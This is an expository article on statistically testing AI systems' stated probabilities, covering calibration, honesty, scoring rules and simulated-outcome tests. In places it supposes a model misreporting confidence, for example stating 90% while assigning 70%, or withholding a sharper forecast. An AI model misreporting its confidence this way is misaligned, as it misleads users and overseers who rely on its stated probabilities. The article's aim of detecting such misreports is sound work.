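# Testing AI probability reports against outcomes simulated from them

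## What would it mean for an AI's stated probabilities to be honest?

A probability forecast states how likely something is, such as an 80% chance of rain tomorrow or a 90% chance that an answer is correct. Meteorologists have made such forecasts for about a century, and AI systems now make them too, often to state confidence in their own answers. No single outcome can refute a forecast between 0% and 100%, but a long run of forecasts can show a pattern. One way to look for a pattern is to assume the stated probabilities are correct, simulate outcomes from them many times, and see whether the real outcomes resemble the simulated ones.

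Suppose a language model answers 20 questions and gives each answer a 90% chance of being right. We would expect 18 right answers, but only 14 are right. The shortfall could be bad luck, if answers of this kind really are right 90% of the time. It could be poor self-knowledge, if the model's own assessment was 90% and that was too high. It could also be misreporting, if the model's own assessment was nearer 70% but it reported 90%. Statistical tests can help a good deal in judging whether the cause was bad luck. Telling poor self-knowledge from misreporting is much harder, because both produce the same record of 20 reports and 14 right answers.

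### Calibration, refinement and honesty

Calibration applies only to sets of forecasts. A set is calibrated when, for every stated probability p, a fraction p of the events given that probability occur. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of them, so those forecasts were a little low.

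A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing which days will be rainy. If it rains on 30% of days in some town, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) calls such a forecaster "clearly useless". This forecaster lacks refinement, because the forecasts do not separate rainy days from dry ones. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) gives an exact definition, by which calibrated forecaster A is at least as refined as calibrated forecaster B if one could statistically imitate B's forecasts by passing A's through a noisy channel. For example, anyone can produce the constant 30% forecast from forecasts that are always 0% or 100% and always correct, but nobody can do the reverse. The definition leaves some pairs of forecasters unranked, because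 sometimes neither one's forecasts are a noisy version of the other's.

An AI's stated probability is honest if it equals the probability the AI itself assigns, so far as it assigns one. Honesty in this sense doesn't depend on the outcome, so an honest report can be badly wrong.

Suppose it rains every other day. The first column of the table gives the probability of rain that each of five systems itself assigns, and the second gives the probability it reports.

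| Assigns | Reports | Calibrated | Separates wet days from dry | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry | the same | yes | yes | yes |
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry | 50% every day | yes | no | no |
| 100% on wet days, 0% on dry | 75% on wet days, 25% on dry | no | yes | no |
| 90% every day | the same | no | no | yes |
| 50% every day | the same | yes | no | yes |

The system that reports 75% and 25% sorts the days perfectly into two groups but assigns each group the wrong probability. A user who noticed this could correct the two numbers and have a perfect forecast. No such correction would improve a constant 50%. In the table, that report comes both from a system that has the correct forecast but withholds it and from a system that has no information about the weather. The two systems have the same reports and the same outcomes every day.

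In *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (2011), Lai, Gross and Shen credit another 1983 paper, by DeGroot and Fienberg, with the general point that well-calibrated forecasts need not reflect the forecaster's "honest subjective probabilities".

Honesty is connected to calibration through the forecaster's own opinion. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must give probability one to being well calibrated in the long run. That probability is the forecaster's own, and the actual outcomes may not bear it out. Dawid found the result awkward, since such a forecaster has to dismiss any chance of being miscalibrated, however bad the record. But the result is useful for testing, because it commits an honest and coherent forecaster to a definite claim about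 the record that an observer can check. A forecaster who "cheats", in Dawid's word, by quoting probabilities they don't believe, may improve the apparent calibration to a limited extent. But the match between average forecast and observed proportion may not hold on other selections of days, even when the observer makes each selection before seeing the outcome.

### What counts as a report

A weather forecaster announces one number. With a language model there are at least three places to look for it.

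The model can write a percentage next to its answer. The tester can instead use the probabilities the model computed while generating the answer. Language models generate text in short pieces called tokens, and at each step they compute a probability for every possible next token. Testers often summarize the probabilities of an answer's tokens by their geometric mean, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The tester can also ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the generation, and count how often each answer appears. An answer that appears in 7 of 10 samples gets 70%.

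An AI can also express its confidence in words. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats phrases such as "I am certain that" inside a longer text as statements of confidence, and measures their calibration by whether a reader who relies on the text makes calibrated forecasts. But hedges are imprecise. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) asked people what range of confidence an English hedge conveyed, and the average range was about 23 percentage points wide.

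These channels disagree considerably, and even their ranking depends on the kind of question. Terranova and colleagues compared them in 23 open models, with ten samples per question for the counting method. On multiple-choice questions, the token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the sample frequencies, the verbal hedges, and finally the written percentages. Some of the stated confidences in a preferred answer fell below 25% on questions with four options, even though the likeliest of four options must have at least a 25% chance. On open-ended questions, which they tried with a smaller group of models, the hedges did better than the token probabilities.

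Whether a model appears overconfident also depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer, its written confidence and the verdict on its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring token probability. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations. The average token score for the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked the model for its best guess and a probability. The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. In 8 combinations, the prompt also changed whether written or token confidence was better calibrated. Most of the change in token scores came from the wording of the instruction. Saying that a model "is overconfident"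 is therefore not very informative without naming the channel and the prompt, and the same applies to any verdict from simulated outcomes.

Companies that sell access to their models often withhold the token probabilities, which leaves outsiders with written percentages and repeated sampling. The written percentages can be almost uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (small by current standards) give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right. It also reports that the models' internal states still contain usable information about which answers are right.

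Asking which of these numbers would be the honest one assumes that the system has a probability of its own, and some experimental evidence suggests that models have at least something like one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models from 2024 and 2025 a set of 1,000 four-option factual questions, first requiring an answer and then allowing them to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect roughly ten times as large as that of the other explanations they tested, such as how easily outside sources could supply the answer. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they also measured the average difference in internal activity between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials. When they added this difference to the model's activity on new questions, it abstained less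 often, and when they subtracted it, the model abstained more.

This is good evidence that the model uses an internal confidence signal to decide what to do, at least in this one task, but weaker evidence that there is a single number a report could match. Token probability and written confidence each partly predicted abstention, and Kumaran and colleagues concluded that they each capture only part of a richer internal state. If that is right, "the probability the system assigns" is a simplification, and honesty is a matter of degree. A written 90% is clearly a misreport if the system's internal state and behaviour both fit something near 60%, but if they fit something near 85%, there may be no fact about whether it is a misreport.

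### Scores and tests

Unlike honesty, calibration can be measured from reports and outcomes alone. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the reports into bins of similar size, takes the absolute difference between the average report and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each by the number of reports in its bin. The 20 answers at 90% fall in one bin, so their ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. Adding 20 answers at 60%, of which 13 are right, lowers the ECE to ½ × 0.20 + ½ × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.125.

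The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. (Some authors sum over both outcomes, which doubles the score.) Each of the 14 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 6 wrong ones contributes 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (0.14 + 4.86)/20 = 0.25, the same as if the model had reported 50% every time.

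That 0.25 is the sum of two parts. The calibration part is the squared gap between report and frequency, (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. The refinement part is the remaining 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which arises because right and wrong answers get the same number. Relabelling every 90% as 70% would remove the 0.04 and leave the 0.21 unchanged. Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* that anyone looking for expertise should look at the Brier score, since a forecaster with no expertise can make the calibration part as small as desired.

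The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports what it believes. Let p be the probability the system assigns and q the one it reports. The event happens with probability p, as the system sees it, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on q, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when q = p. With p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21 and a report of 0.9 has 0.25. However, Lai and colleagues point out that the absolute difference is not a proper score. With p = 0.7, an honest report has an expected error of 0.42 and a report of 1 has 0.30, so this score would reward the system for exaggerating.

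A proper scoring rule rewards honesty if the letter p in its derivation stands for the forecaster's belief, as in DeGroot and Fienberg, and accuracy if p stands for the true probability of the event, as in much of the machine-learning literature. A good score on actual outcomes is evidence of accuracy, but it shows honesty only if we also assume that the forecaster was trying to get the best expected score. DeGroot and Fienberg saw "little reason" to believe that forecasters generally want to. The assumption is more plausible for an AI system whose developers trained it on such a score, as Band and colleagues did with Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They rewarded it with the logarithm of the probability that a reader of its text gave to the correct answer, which is another proper rule. Even then, the training shapes what the system does on average, and the system may have other incentives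 in a different setting.

An observer can't judge from these numbers alone whether 14 right out of 20 is surprising. That requires a null model, an assumption definite enough to calculate with. Here the null model is that each outcome was drawn with exactly the stated probability and, in the simplest version, independently of the others. Twenty draws at 90% then give 18 successes on average, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 1.3. The test statistic is the single number the tester computes from the reports and outcomes to compare with this expectation, such as the count of right answers, the ECE or the Brier score. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. If a model gives 90% to three answers and gets two wrong, the probability of two or more errors is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The probability of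 14 or fewer right out of 20 is about 0.01, so bad luck is a possible but poor explanation.

Anyone reporting the p-value also has to give the size of the gap, 20 percentage points in this case, because a small p-value does not mean a large error. Lai and colleagues object that perfect prediction is an unrealistic benchmark, since no forecaster meets it exactly and, with enough forecasts, the test will detect departures too small to matter. A p-value of 0.01 also does not mean that there is a 1% chance that the reports were sound.

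When the reports are mixed (some at 3%, some at 55%, some at 90%) and the test uses a statistic like the ECE, exact calculation quickly becomes difficult, so the tester uses simulation. For each report, the computer draws a success or failure, using the stated probability as the chance of success. It computes the test statistic on these simulated outcomes and repeats the process thousands of times. The results show how the statistic would vary if every report were exactly right, and the tester checks where the real value falls in that range. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a forum post on human forecasters, starts from the same idea that a forecaster's own probabilities imply an expected score, and that an actual score far from it suggests a problem. For the 20 answers at 90%, the expected Brier score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while the model got 0.25. Simulation adds the spread around 0.09, which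 shows how much of the difference chance could explain.

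## How are outcomes simulated from the stated probabilities?

To run the test, one needs the system's reports, the real outcomes and a test statistic chosen beforehand. The steps are as follows.

1. Keep every report as it is.
2. For each report, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the stated probability, the event happens in the simulation. Otherwise it does not.
3. Compute the test statistic from the reports and the simulated outcomes, in exactly the same way as for the real outcomes.
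4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, drawing new random numbers each time. Call the number of repetitions B.
5. Count the simulated values that are at least as extreme as the real one. If there are r of them, the p-value is (1 + r)/(B + 1).

For the model that gave 90% to each of 20 answers, one simulation is like tossing a coin 20 times when it lands heads 90% of the time, with heads counting as a right answer. About three quarters of the simulations produce 17, 18 or 19 heads. The exact probability of 14 or fewer is 0.0113, so about 113 of 9,999 simulations should have 14 or fewer, which makes the p-value about 114/10,000, or 0.011. The ECE gives the same p-value because it is 0.20 or more only when 14 or fewer answers are right. The Brier score also gives the same p-value because it rises with every wrong answer.

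The simulated p-value varies a little from run to run. In this example, its standard error is about 0.003 with 1,000 simulations and 0.0003 with 100,000. Running many simulations takes little computation because the AI system does not have to answer anything again.

Reports of exactly 0% or 100% need a separate check. An answer reported at 100% is correct in every simulation, so a single wrong answer at 100% refutes the null model, even if the ECE of the whole set looks ordinary.

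### Reports that differ

Suppose the model gives ten of its twenty answers a 90% probability of being right and the other ten 60%. The expected number of right answers is 9 + 6 = 15. The variances of independent draws add, so the standard deviation is √(10 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.6 × 0.4) = √3.3, or about 1.8.

The number of successes among independent events with different probabilities follows what statisticians call a Poisson-binomial distribution. A computer can work it out exactly by taking the reports one at a time. Before the first report, the count is certainly zero. Adding a report p changes the probabilities according to the rule

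new P(k) = old P(k) × (1 − p) + old P(k − 1) × p,

because there are two ways to reach k successes: having k already and failing, or having k − 1 and succeeding. After one report of 90% and one of 60%, the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 successes are 0.04, 0.42 and 0.54.

Continuing to 20 reports gives a probability of 0.38 for 14 or fewer right answers, so the score that looked suspicious when every report was 90% is ordinary here. The probability falls to 0.031 for 11 or fewer and 0.009 for 10 or fewer. Treating all 20 reports as 75%, their average, and using the ordinary binomial distribution would spread the count slightly too widely (a standard deviation of 1.94 instead of 1.82) and give 0.041 instead of 0.031 for 11 or fewer.

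The count of correct answers can be tested without simulation, but it ignores which answers were right. A total of 14 could consist of four of the ten answers at 90% and all ten of the answers at 60%. With one bin for each stated probability, the ECE would then be ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.45, while simulations from the same reports have an average ECE of about 0.10. For the ECE and most other statistics, simulation is much easier than exact calculation once there are many different reports, and the choice among these statistics matters a good deal.

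### More than two options

Suppose a model states probabilities of 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% for options A, B, C and D. The tester can simulate only whether A is correct, by tossing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Alternatively, the tester can draw the correct option from the whole distribution, using a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.70 makes A correct, one from 0.70 to 0.90 makes B correct, one from 0.90 to 0.98 makes C correct, and anything higher makes D correct. Tossing a separate coin for each option would not work, because two options could come out correct, or none.

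Drawing from the whole distribution can expose errors that a test of only the most probable option misses. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a classifier assigns 10%, 30% and 60% to three options, using each of the six possible orders equally often. The option given 60% is correct 60% of the time. Each option is also calibrated on its own. For example, the first option is correct in 10% of all cases where it is given 10%. But when the classifier states 10%, 30% and 60%, in that order, the true frequencies are 20%, 20% and 60%. A tester with enough data can find this error if the test statistic compares whole predictions.

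The method also works for forecasts of quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature, if the forecaster states a full distribution. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2022) uses it this way, but Gneiting and Resin warn there that the result can mislead a tester about the source of a problem. If a forecaster always states the right mean but too small a spread, the simulated outcomes cluster too closely around the mean. The real outcomes tend to fall farther from it, so a tester checking the means might conclude that they were wrong. This can't happen with yes-or-no events, because a single probability fixes the whole distribution.

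A language model's written percentages may not form a probability distribution. If they add up to 110%, for example, the tester has to rescale them before drawing outcomes, so the test applies to the rescaled numbers rather than the ones the model wrote.

### Why the error rate is right

When the reports are fixed, the test at the 5% level rejects a true null model no more than 5% of the time, even with 20 reports. Many other statistical tests meet this limit only approximately, and only with large samples.

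If the null model is true, the real outcomes are independent draws from the stated probabilities, just like the simulated ones. With 99 simulations, the tester has 100 sets of outcomes for the same reports. These sets are exchangeable, which means that swapping any two of them leaves their joint probability unchanged. The real value of the test statistic is therefore equally likely to have any rank from most to least extreme. The p-value is 0.05 or less exactly when the real value is among the five most extreme, so the chance of such a p-value is 5 in 100. If values can tie, the chance is 5 in 100 or lower.

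This argument holds for any number of reports and any statistic, as long as the tester chooses the statistic before looking at the outcomes. A tester who looks first and then picks the statistic that makes the record look worst treats the real set of outcomes differently from the simulated sets.

The same argument is the reason for adding 1 in the p-value formula, since the real set counts as one of the B + 1. Without the added 1, the p-value could be zero, although no finite number of simulations can show that a result is impossible. The error rate would also be slightly too high. With 100 simulations, a tester who used r/B at the 5% level would reject a true null model in 6 cases out of 101.

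When the statistic takes only a few values, the way ties are counted can change the test's error rate substantially. For the 20 answers at 90%, suppose the tester counted only simulated sets with strictly fewer right answers than the real one. A score of 16 would then get a p-value of 0.043, the probability of 15 or fewer, and the tester would reject the null model at the 5% level. But scores of 16 or fewer occur 13% of the time when the reports are correct, so the test would wrongly reject the null model that often. Counting ties, as step 5 does, lowers the error rate to 4.3%.

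Silva Filho and colleagues apply the test to a toy classifier with 30 cases and three classes, whose ECE averages 0.1787 across the classes. They hold the predictions fixed and draw 1,000 new sets of labels from the stated distributions. The p-value, which is the share of simulated averages strictly larger than 0.1787, is about 0.016. They leave out the added 1, but including it would only raise the p-value to 0.017. With 1,000 simulations, the p-value has a standard error of 0.004, so the evidence against this classifier is fairly strong, but the third decimal is unreliable.

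The survey also illustrates a version of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test on the same 30 cases. This older method sorts cases into bins and compares the observed and expected counts using a standard chi-squared distribution. Its p-value is 0.0003, about fifty times smaller than the other test's. The two tests use different statistics, so their p-values need not agree. But about two thirds of the Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic comes from a single cell, where the predictions implied 0.4 cases and three occurred, and the chi-squared approximation is poor when expected counts are so small. Silva Filho and colleagues advise against using the test on so few cases. A tester could keep the same statistic and simulate its distribution instead of relying on the approximation.

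The simulated test is exact only if the outcomes are independent, given the reports. Widmann, Zachariah and Lindsten (2022) point out in *Calibration tests beyond classification* that a model is calibrated if and only if a report and its real outcome have the same joint distribution as a report and an outcome simulated from it. This applies to a single question, but it extends to the whole set if the questions are an independent random sample. The null model then requires only calibration. If the outcomes are linked, as when one misread table makes ten answers wrong, the simulated sets vary less than real ones would, and the test's 5% level no longer holds.

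### Two kinds of bootstrap

Strictly, a parametric bootstrap fits a probability model to the data and then simulates from the fitted model, though some people use the term for the whole procedure described here. For instance, a tester could estimate from the 14 right answers out of 20 that the AI is right 70% of the time, and then repeatedly simulate 20 answers at 70%. The number right would have a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 2, so the estimate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

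The exactness argument applies because the stated probabilities leave nothing to estimate. It stops applying when the outcomes have helped determine the probabilities. Suppose the tester sees that 14 of the 20 answers were right, relabels all 20 reports as 70%, and tests the new reports on the same answers. The number of right answers equals its expected value, but relabelling this way would produce a match whatever that number was, so the new reports could not have failed. Testing them requires new questions.

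The ordinary bootstrap resamples the real data. The tester draws 20 of the real answers with replacement, each with its report and its outcome, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. The resampled sets have 14 right answers on average, and the middle 95% of sets have between 10 and 18, which gives a range of 50% to 90% for the model's true accuracy.

The ordinary bootstrap does not test the null model, because its resampled sets are centred on what happened, not on what correct reports would have produced. Even a perfectly calibrated system almost always has an ECE above zero by chance. Resampling its real outcomes reproduces these chance deviations, so all the resampled ECEs may be well above zero, and a careless reader could mistake this for proof of miscalibration.

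### Consistency resampling

Consistency resampling is a popular hybrid method that resamples the reports and simulates the outcomes. The tester draws reports from the data with replacement, as many as the data contain, then draws an outcome for each from its stated probability and computes the statistic. Vaicenavicius and colleagues attribute the method to Bröcker and Smith's 2007 paper on weather forecasts and propose it as a general test of calibration for classifiers.

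Vaicenavicius and colleagues resampled the reports because a different set of questions would have led to different reports, and they wanted the simulations to include this variation as well as the randomness of the outcomes. The test of calibration assumes that events given probability p happen with probability p, but their description also allows for drawing outcomes from another assumed relation between stated probability and frequency. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a version that estimates this relation from the data, which is close to a parametric bootstrap in the strict sense.

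Unfortunately, the test can reject calibrated systems too often. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, checked its error rate on artificial data, where they knew the truth. Each data set had 250 predictions over ten options. They generated the predictions at random, in a way that put most of the probability on a few options, as trained classifiers tend to do. Then they generated the correct answers by three different rules:

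- They drew each answer from the prediction itself, so that the predictions were perfectly calibrated.
- They drew the answer from the prediction half of the time, and otherwise made the first option correct.
- They made all ten options equally likely, whatever the prediction.

They measure a prediction's error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the stated and true probabilities. The true calibration error, by their formulas, is 0.45 under the second rule and about 0.71 under the third. They produced 10,000 data sets under each rule and recorded how often each test gave the wrong result.

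Under the first rule, a test at the 5% level should reject about 500 of the 10,000 data sets. Consistency resampling with the ECE rejected too often because its p-values were too small on average, and Widmann and colleagues call the test unreliable. Tests based on the kernel calibration error, a statistic that doesn't use bins, had about the right error rate on the same data, so the problem was the procedure rather than anything unusual about the artificial predictions.

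Repeated reports are a likely cause. Drawing 250 reports with replacement from a set of 250 gives only about 158 different ones on average. All copies of a report fall into the same bin, where their chance errors partly cancel.

If a report of 50% is alone in its bin, the gap between report and outcome is 0.5 whether or not the event happens. If resampling puts two copies of the report in the bin, then in half of the simulations one event happens and the other does not, so the observed frequency is 50% and the gap is zero. In the other half, the gap is still 0.5. The average gap therefore drops from 0.5 to 0.25, although the forecaster's calibration has not changed.

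Resampling the reports can give a perfectly calibrated forecaster almost the smallest p-value possible. Suppose there are 250 slightly different reports, all very close to 50%, and the bins are so narrow that each report has its own. The real ECE is then about 0.50, however good the forecaster. If the tester keeps the reports fixed, every simulated ECE is also about 0.50, so the real one is not unusual. If the tester resamples the reports, the simulated ECE averages about 0.34 and practically never reaches 0.50.

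Such narrow bins arise easily when a question has ten options, though nobody would choose them for a question with two. Widmann and colleagues used a common scheme that splits each option's probability into ten intervals. This creates more than 90,000 possible bins for only 250 predictions, so many predictions must have been alone or nearly alone in their bins.

Two of their other results fit this explanation. The p-values became less reliable as the number of options increased, which would isolate the predictions further. The decline was smaller when they adapted the bins to the data so that each held at least five predictions. A few repeats should make little difference when every bin already holds a hundred reports, and resampling 20 identical reports of 90% changes nothing.

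Resampling can also make the p-value too large. This happens with the ten reports of 90% and ten of 60% when the statistic is the number of right answers. A resampled set may contain seven reports of 90% and thirteen of 60%, or the reverse, which adds variation that the actual set doesn't have. With resampling, each simulated answer is right with probability 75%, independently of the others, so the probability of 11 or fewer right answers is 0.041, the same as if every report were 75%. The correct probability for these reports is 0.031.

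Keeping the reports fixed avoids both errors. Silva Filho and colleagues do so in their toy example, although they credit Vaicenavicius and colleagues with the test. Gneiting and Resin also keep the forecasts fixed, and use the simulated sets for a graph as well as a p-value. They plot the observed frequency against the stated probability, repeat the plot for each simulated set, and shade the region that contains the middle 90% of the simulated curves at each point. Widmann and colleagues did not include the version with fixed reports in their comparison, so the case for it rests on the exchangeability argument. That argument is a proof when outcomes are independent, so a simulation study could add little to it.

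## Which feature of the results should be compared with the simulations?

With fixed reports and independent outcomes, the simulated test keeps its false-alarm rate for any statistic the tester chooses beforehand. But the choice determines which kinds of miscalibration the test can detect. Some statistics can't reveal certain kinds even with a million reports.

The simplest statistic is the total number of right answers, which shows whether the reports are too high or too low on average. Lane calls such measures global and considers them crude, because a model that is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another can still have a total that matches the simulations.

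### The ECE and its null value

The ECE puts the ranges in different bins and adds up the absolute gaps, so chance deviations in different bins accumulate instead of cancelling. Even a perfect forecaster therefore has a positive ECE, and the observed value should be compared with a null ECE. If 20 reports of 90% are correct, the number of right answers differs from 18 by 1.03 on average, so the null ECE is 1.03/20, or about 0.05. The observed ECE of 0.20 is about four times as large.

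The null ECE rises with the number of bins. This is easiest to calculate for a version of the ECE that averages squared gaps. Suppose a calibrated forecaster's n reports spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a bin holds m reports close to p. The squared gap in that bin averages p(1 − p)/m. Weighting it by the bin's share of the reports, m/n, gives p(1 − p)/n, so m drops out. Since p(1 − p) averages 1/6 between 0 and 1, K bins together contribute about K/(6n). Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, derive this result with a small correction for empty bins. With 500 reports and 10 bins, chance alone produces a value of 0.0033, or a typical gap of about 6 percentage points, and with 100 bins the typical gap rises to about 18 points.

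Using very few bins avoids this but can hide real errors. Chatterjee and Barber construct a forecaster whose reports run from 20% to 80% and are always wrong by 20 points. The reports alternate between too low and too high, going through 25 cycles over the range. If the tester divides the range into five equal bins, each bin holds five complete cycles and the errors cancel exactly. Chatterjee and Barber think that standard classifiers usually have smoother errors than this. Errors in written percentages might be less smooth, for instance if a model writes 85% and 90% in different kinds of answers.

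The ECE also gives little weight to errors in probabilities near zero. If events reported at 1% happen 3% of the time, they are three times as common as reported, but the gap is only 2 points. Rare events therefore need to be counted separately.

### The score a forecaster should expect

Recall that an event of probability p and a report of q give an expected Brier score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). If the report is correct, q equals p and only p(1 − p) is left. This is the score that a forecaster's own reports imply. For reports of 90% this self-expected score is 0.09, and the model with 14 right answers out of 20 realised 0.25. A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

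(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p).

Each outcome's deviation from its report thus counts with a weight of 1 − 2p. The statistician David Spiegelhalter turned this into a test in 1986 by dividing the sum of these terms by its standard deviation under the null model. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, give the formula as

z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √[Σ(1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)].

Each of the 14 right answers adds 0.1 × (−0.8) = −0.08 to the numerator, and each of the 6 wrong answers adds (−0.9) × (−0.8) = 0.72. The numerator is 14 × (−0.08) + 6 × 0.72 = 3.2. The denominator for all 20 answers is √(20 × 0.64 × 0.09) = 1.07, so z is about 3.0.

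Under the null model, z is approximately standard normal, and a normal table gives a one-sided p-value of 0.0014 for this result. The exact probability of 14 or fewer right answers is 0.0113, eight times as large. The approximation is poor because the number of right answers out of 20 at 90% has a very lopsided distribution. A tester with few reports should therefore simulate the distribution of z instead of using the table.

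The sign of the difference between the realised and expected scores can indicate whether forecasts are overconfident or underconfident. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Nikos Bosse, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, simulated how distorting forecasts affects a forecaster's "subjective expected score". Each of 1,000 replications had 1,000 events, with true probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Bosse generated the forecasts by multiplying the log odds of the true probabilities, log[p/(1 − p)], by a factor between 0.6 and 1.4. Factors above 1 made the forecasts overconfident by pushing them towards 0% and 100%, and factors below 1 made them underconfident by pulling them towards 50%. The realised score was higher (worse) than the expected score for overconfident forecasters and lower for underconfident ones.

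Most of the change was in the expected score. For example, a factor of 1.4 turns a correct forecast of 80% into 87%. The expected Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.11, because a more confident forecast implies fewer surprises, but the realised score rises only from 0.16 to about 0.166. The overconfidence is therefore hard to see in the realised score alone, but clear when that score is compared with the expected one.

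Bosse also added random noise to the log odds. This mainly worsened the realised score, but it also made the forecasts somewhat overconfident. By combining noise with underconfidence, Bosse could worsen the realised score while keeping the expected score roughly constant. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects several faults at once, and it can be near zero even when the forecasts have faults.

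A forecaster who always says 50% shows no gap between the actual and expected Brier scores, because the weight 1 − 2p is zero at 50%. Both scores are 0.25 whatever happens. The denominator of z is also zero, so the test cannot be computed. Near 50% the weight is small, which explains Bosse's finding that over- and underconfidence produced the largest gaps on easy questions, where the true probability is close to 0 or 1.

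### Errors that cancel

Each row of this table describes a constructed record and gives its approximate two-sided p-values from three tests. The ECE uses one bin for each stated probability.

| Record | Total right | Brier gap (z) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 at 90%, 14 right | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 at 90%, 80 right; 100 at 60%, 70 right | 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| 100 at 90%, 85 right; 100 at 70%, 80 right | 0.4 | 1 | 0.02 |
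| 100 at 50%, 65 right | 0.004 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 20 each at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, with 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 right | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

When all reports are 90%, the three statistics contain the same information. In the second record, the model is 10 points overconfident in one group and 10 points underconfident in the other. It gets 150 answers right, which is exactly the total its reports imply. The two errors do not fully cancel in the Brier gap, because errors at 90% have four times the weight of errors at 60%.

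The third record is built so that the Brier gap cancels instead. The shortfall of 5 correct answers at 90% is weighted by 0.8 per answer, and the surplus of 10 at 70% by 0.4 per answer, so z is exactly zero and only the ECE detects the problem.

In the last record, every group is two answers short. This bias is plain in the total but not in the ECE, which is 0.10 against a null value of 0.075. The ECE measures each group's shortfall separately and doesn't take into account that all five are in the same direction. Pooling the groups therefore helps when their errors have the same sign and hurts when they don't.

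Errors can still cancel when the reports are separated by stated probability. Suppose a model reports 80% for each of its answers to 50 geography questions and 50 arithmetic questions, and gets 48 of the geography questions and 32 of the arithmetic questions right. That makes 80 right out of 100, so any statistic computed from the reports and outcomes alone will show a perfect match. A tester who looks at the arithmetic questions separately will find 32 right, where the reports imply an average of 40 with a standard deviation of 2.8.

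Lane describes a "grouping diagram", which splits the cases in each bin into two groups by their input features, using the split that makes the difference in accuracy as large as possible. Choosing groups this way exaggerates the difference, since chance alone will make some groups look bad. Fixing the groups in advance, by topic for example, is safer. The tester can then use the largest standardized gap in any group as the test statistic and compute the same maximum in every simulated set, which automatically accounts for the number of groups. Dawid's theorem supports tests on such subsets, since a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated on them as well as on the whole record.

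### Reliability curves with simulated bands

Gneiting and Resin's graph of observed frequency against stated probability is a reliability curve, on which perfect calibration is the diagonal. It shows where the errors are and in which direction, which a single number cannot. But the curve is usually drawn by grouping forecasts into bins, and its shape depends on the bins chosen. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted the same daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three very different curves.

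They solve this by letting the data determine the bins, on the assumption that the true probability never falls as the stated one rises. The algorithm sorts the outcomes by their reports and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed frequency goes down. Suppose five events, from the lowest report to the highest, turn out no, yes, no, yes, yes. The frequencies start as 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The frequency drops from the second event to the third, so the algorithm merges these two and gives both a frequency of 0.5. The result is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

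Dimitriadis and colleagues draw two kinds of band. A consistency band lies around the diagonal and shows how far the curve would stray from it if the reports were correct, as does the region that Gneiting and Resin shade. This band shows the simulated test as a graph. A confidence band lies around the observed curve and shows which true frequencies are compatible with the data, and therefore how wrong the reports could be.

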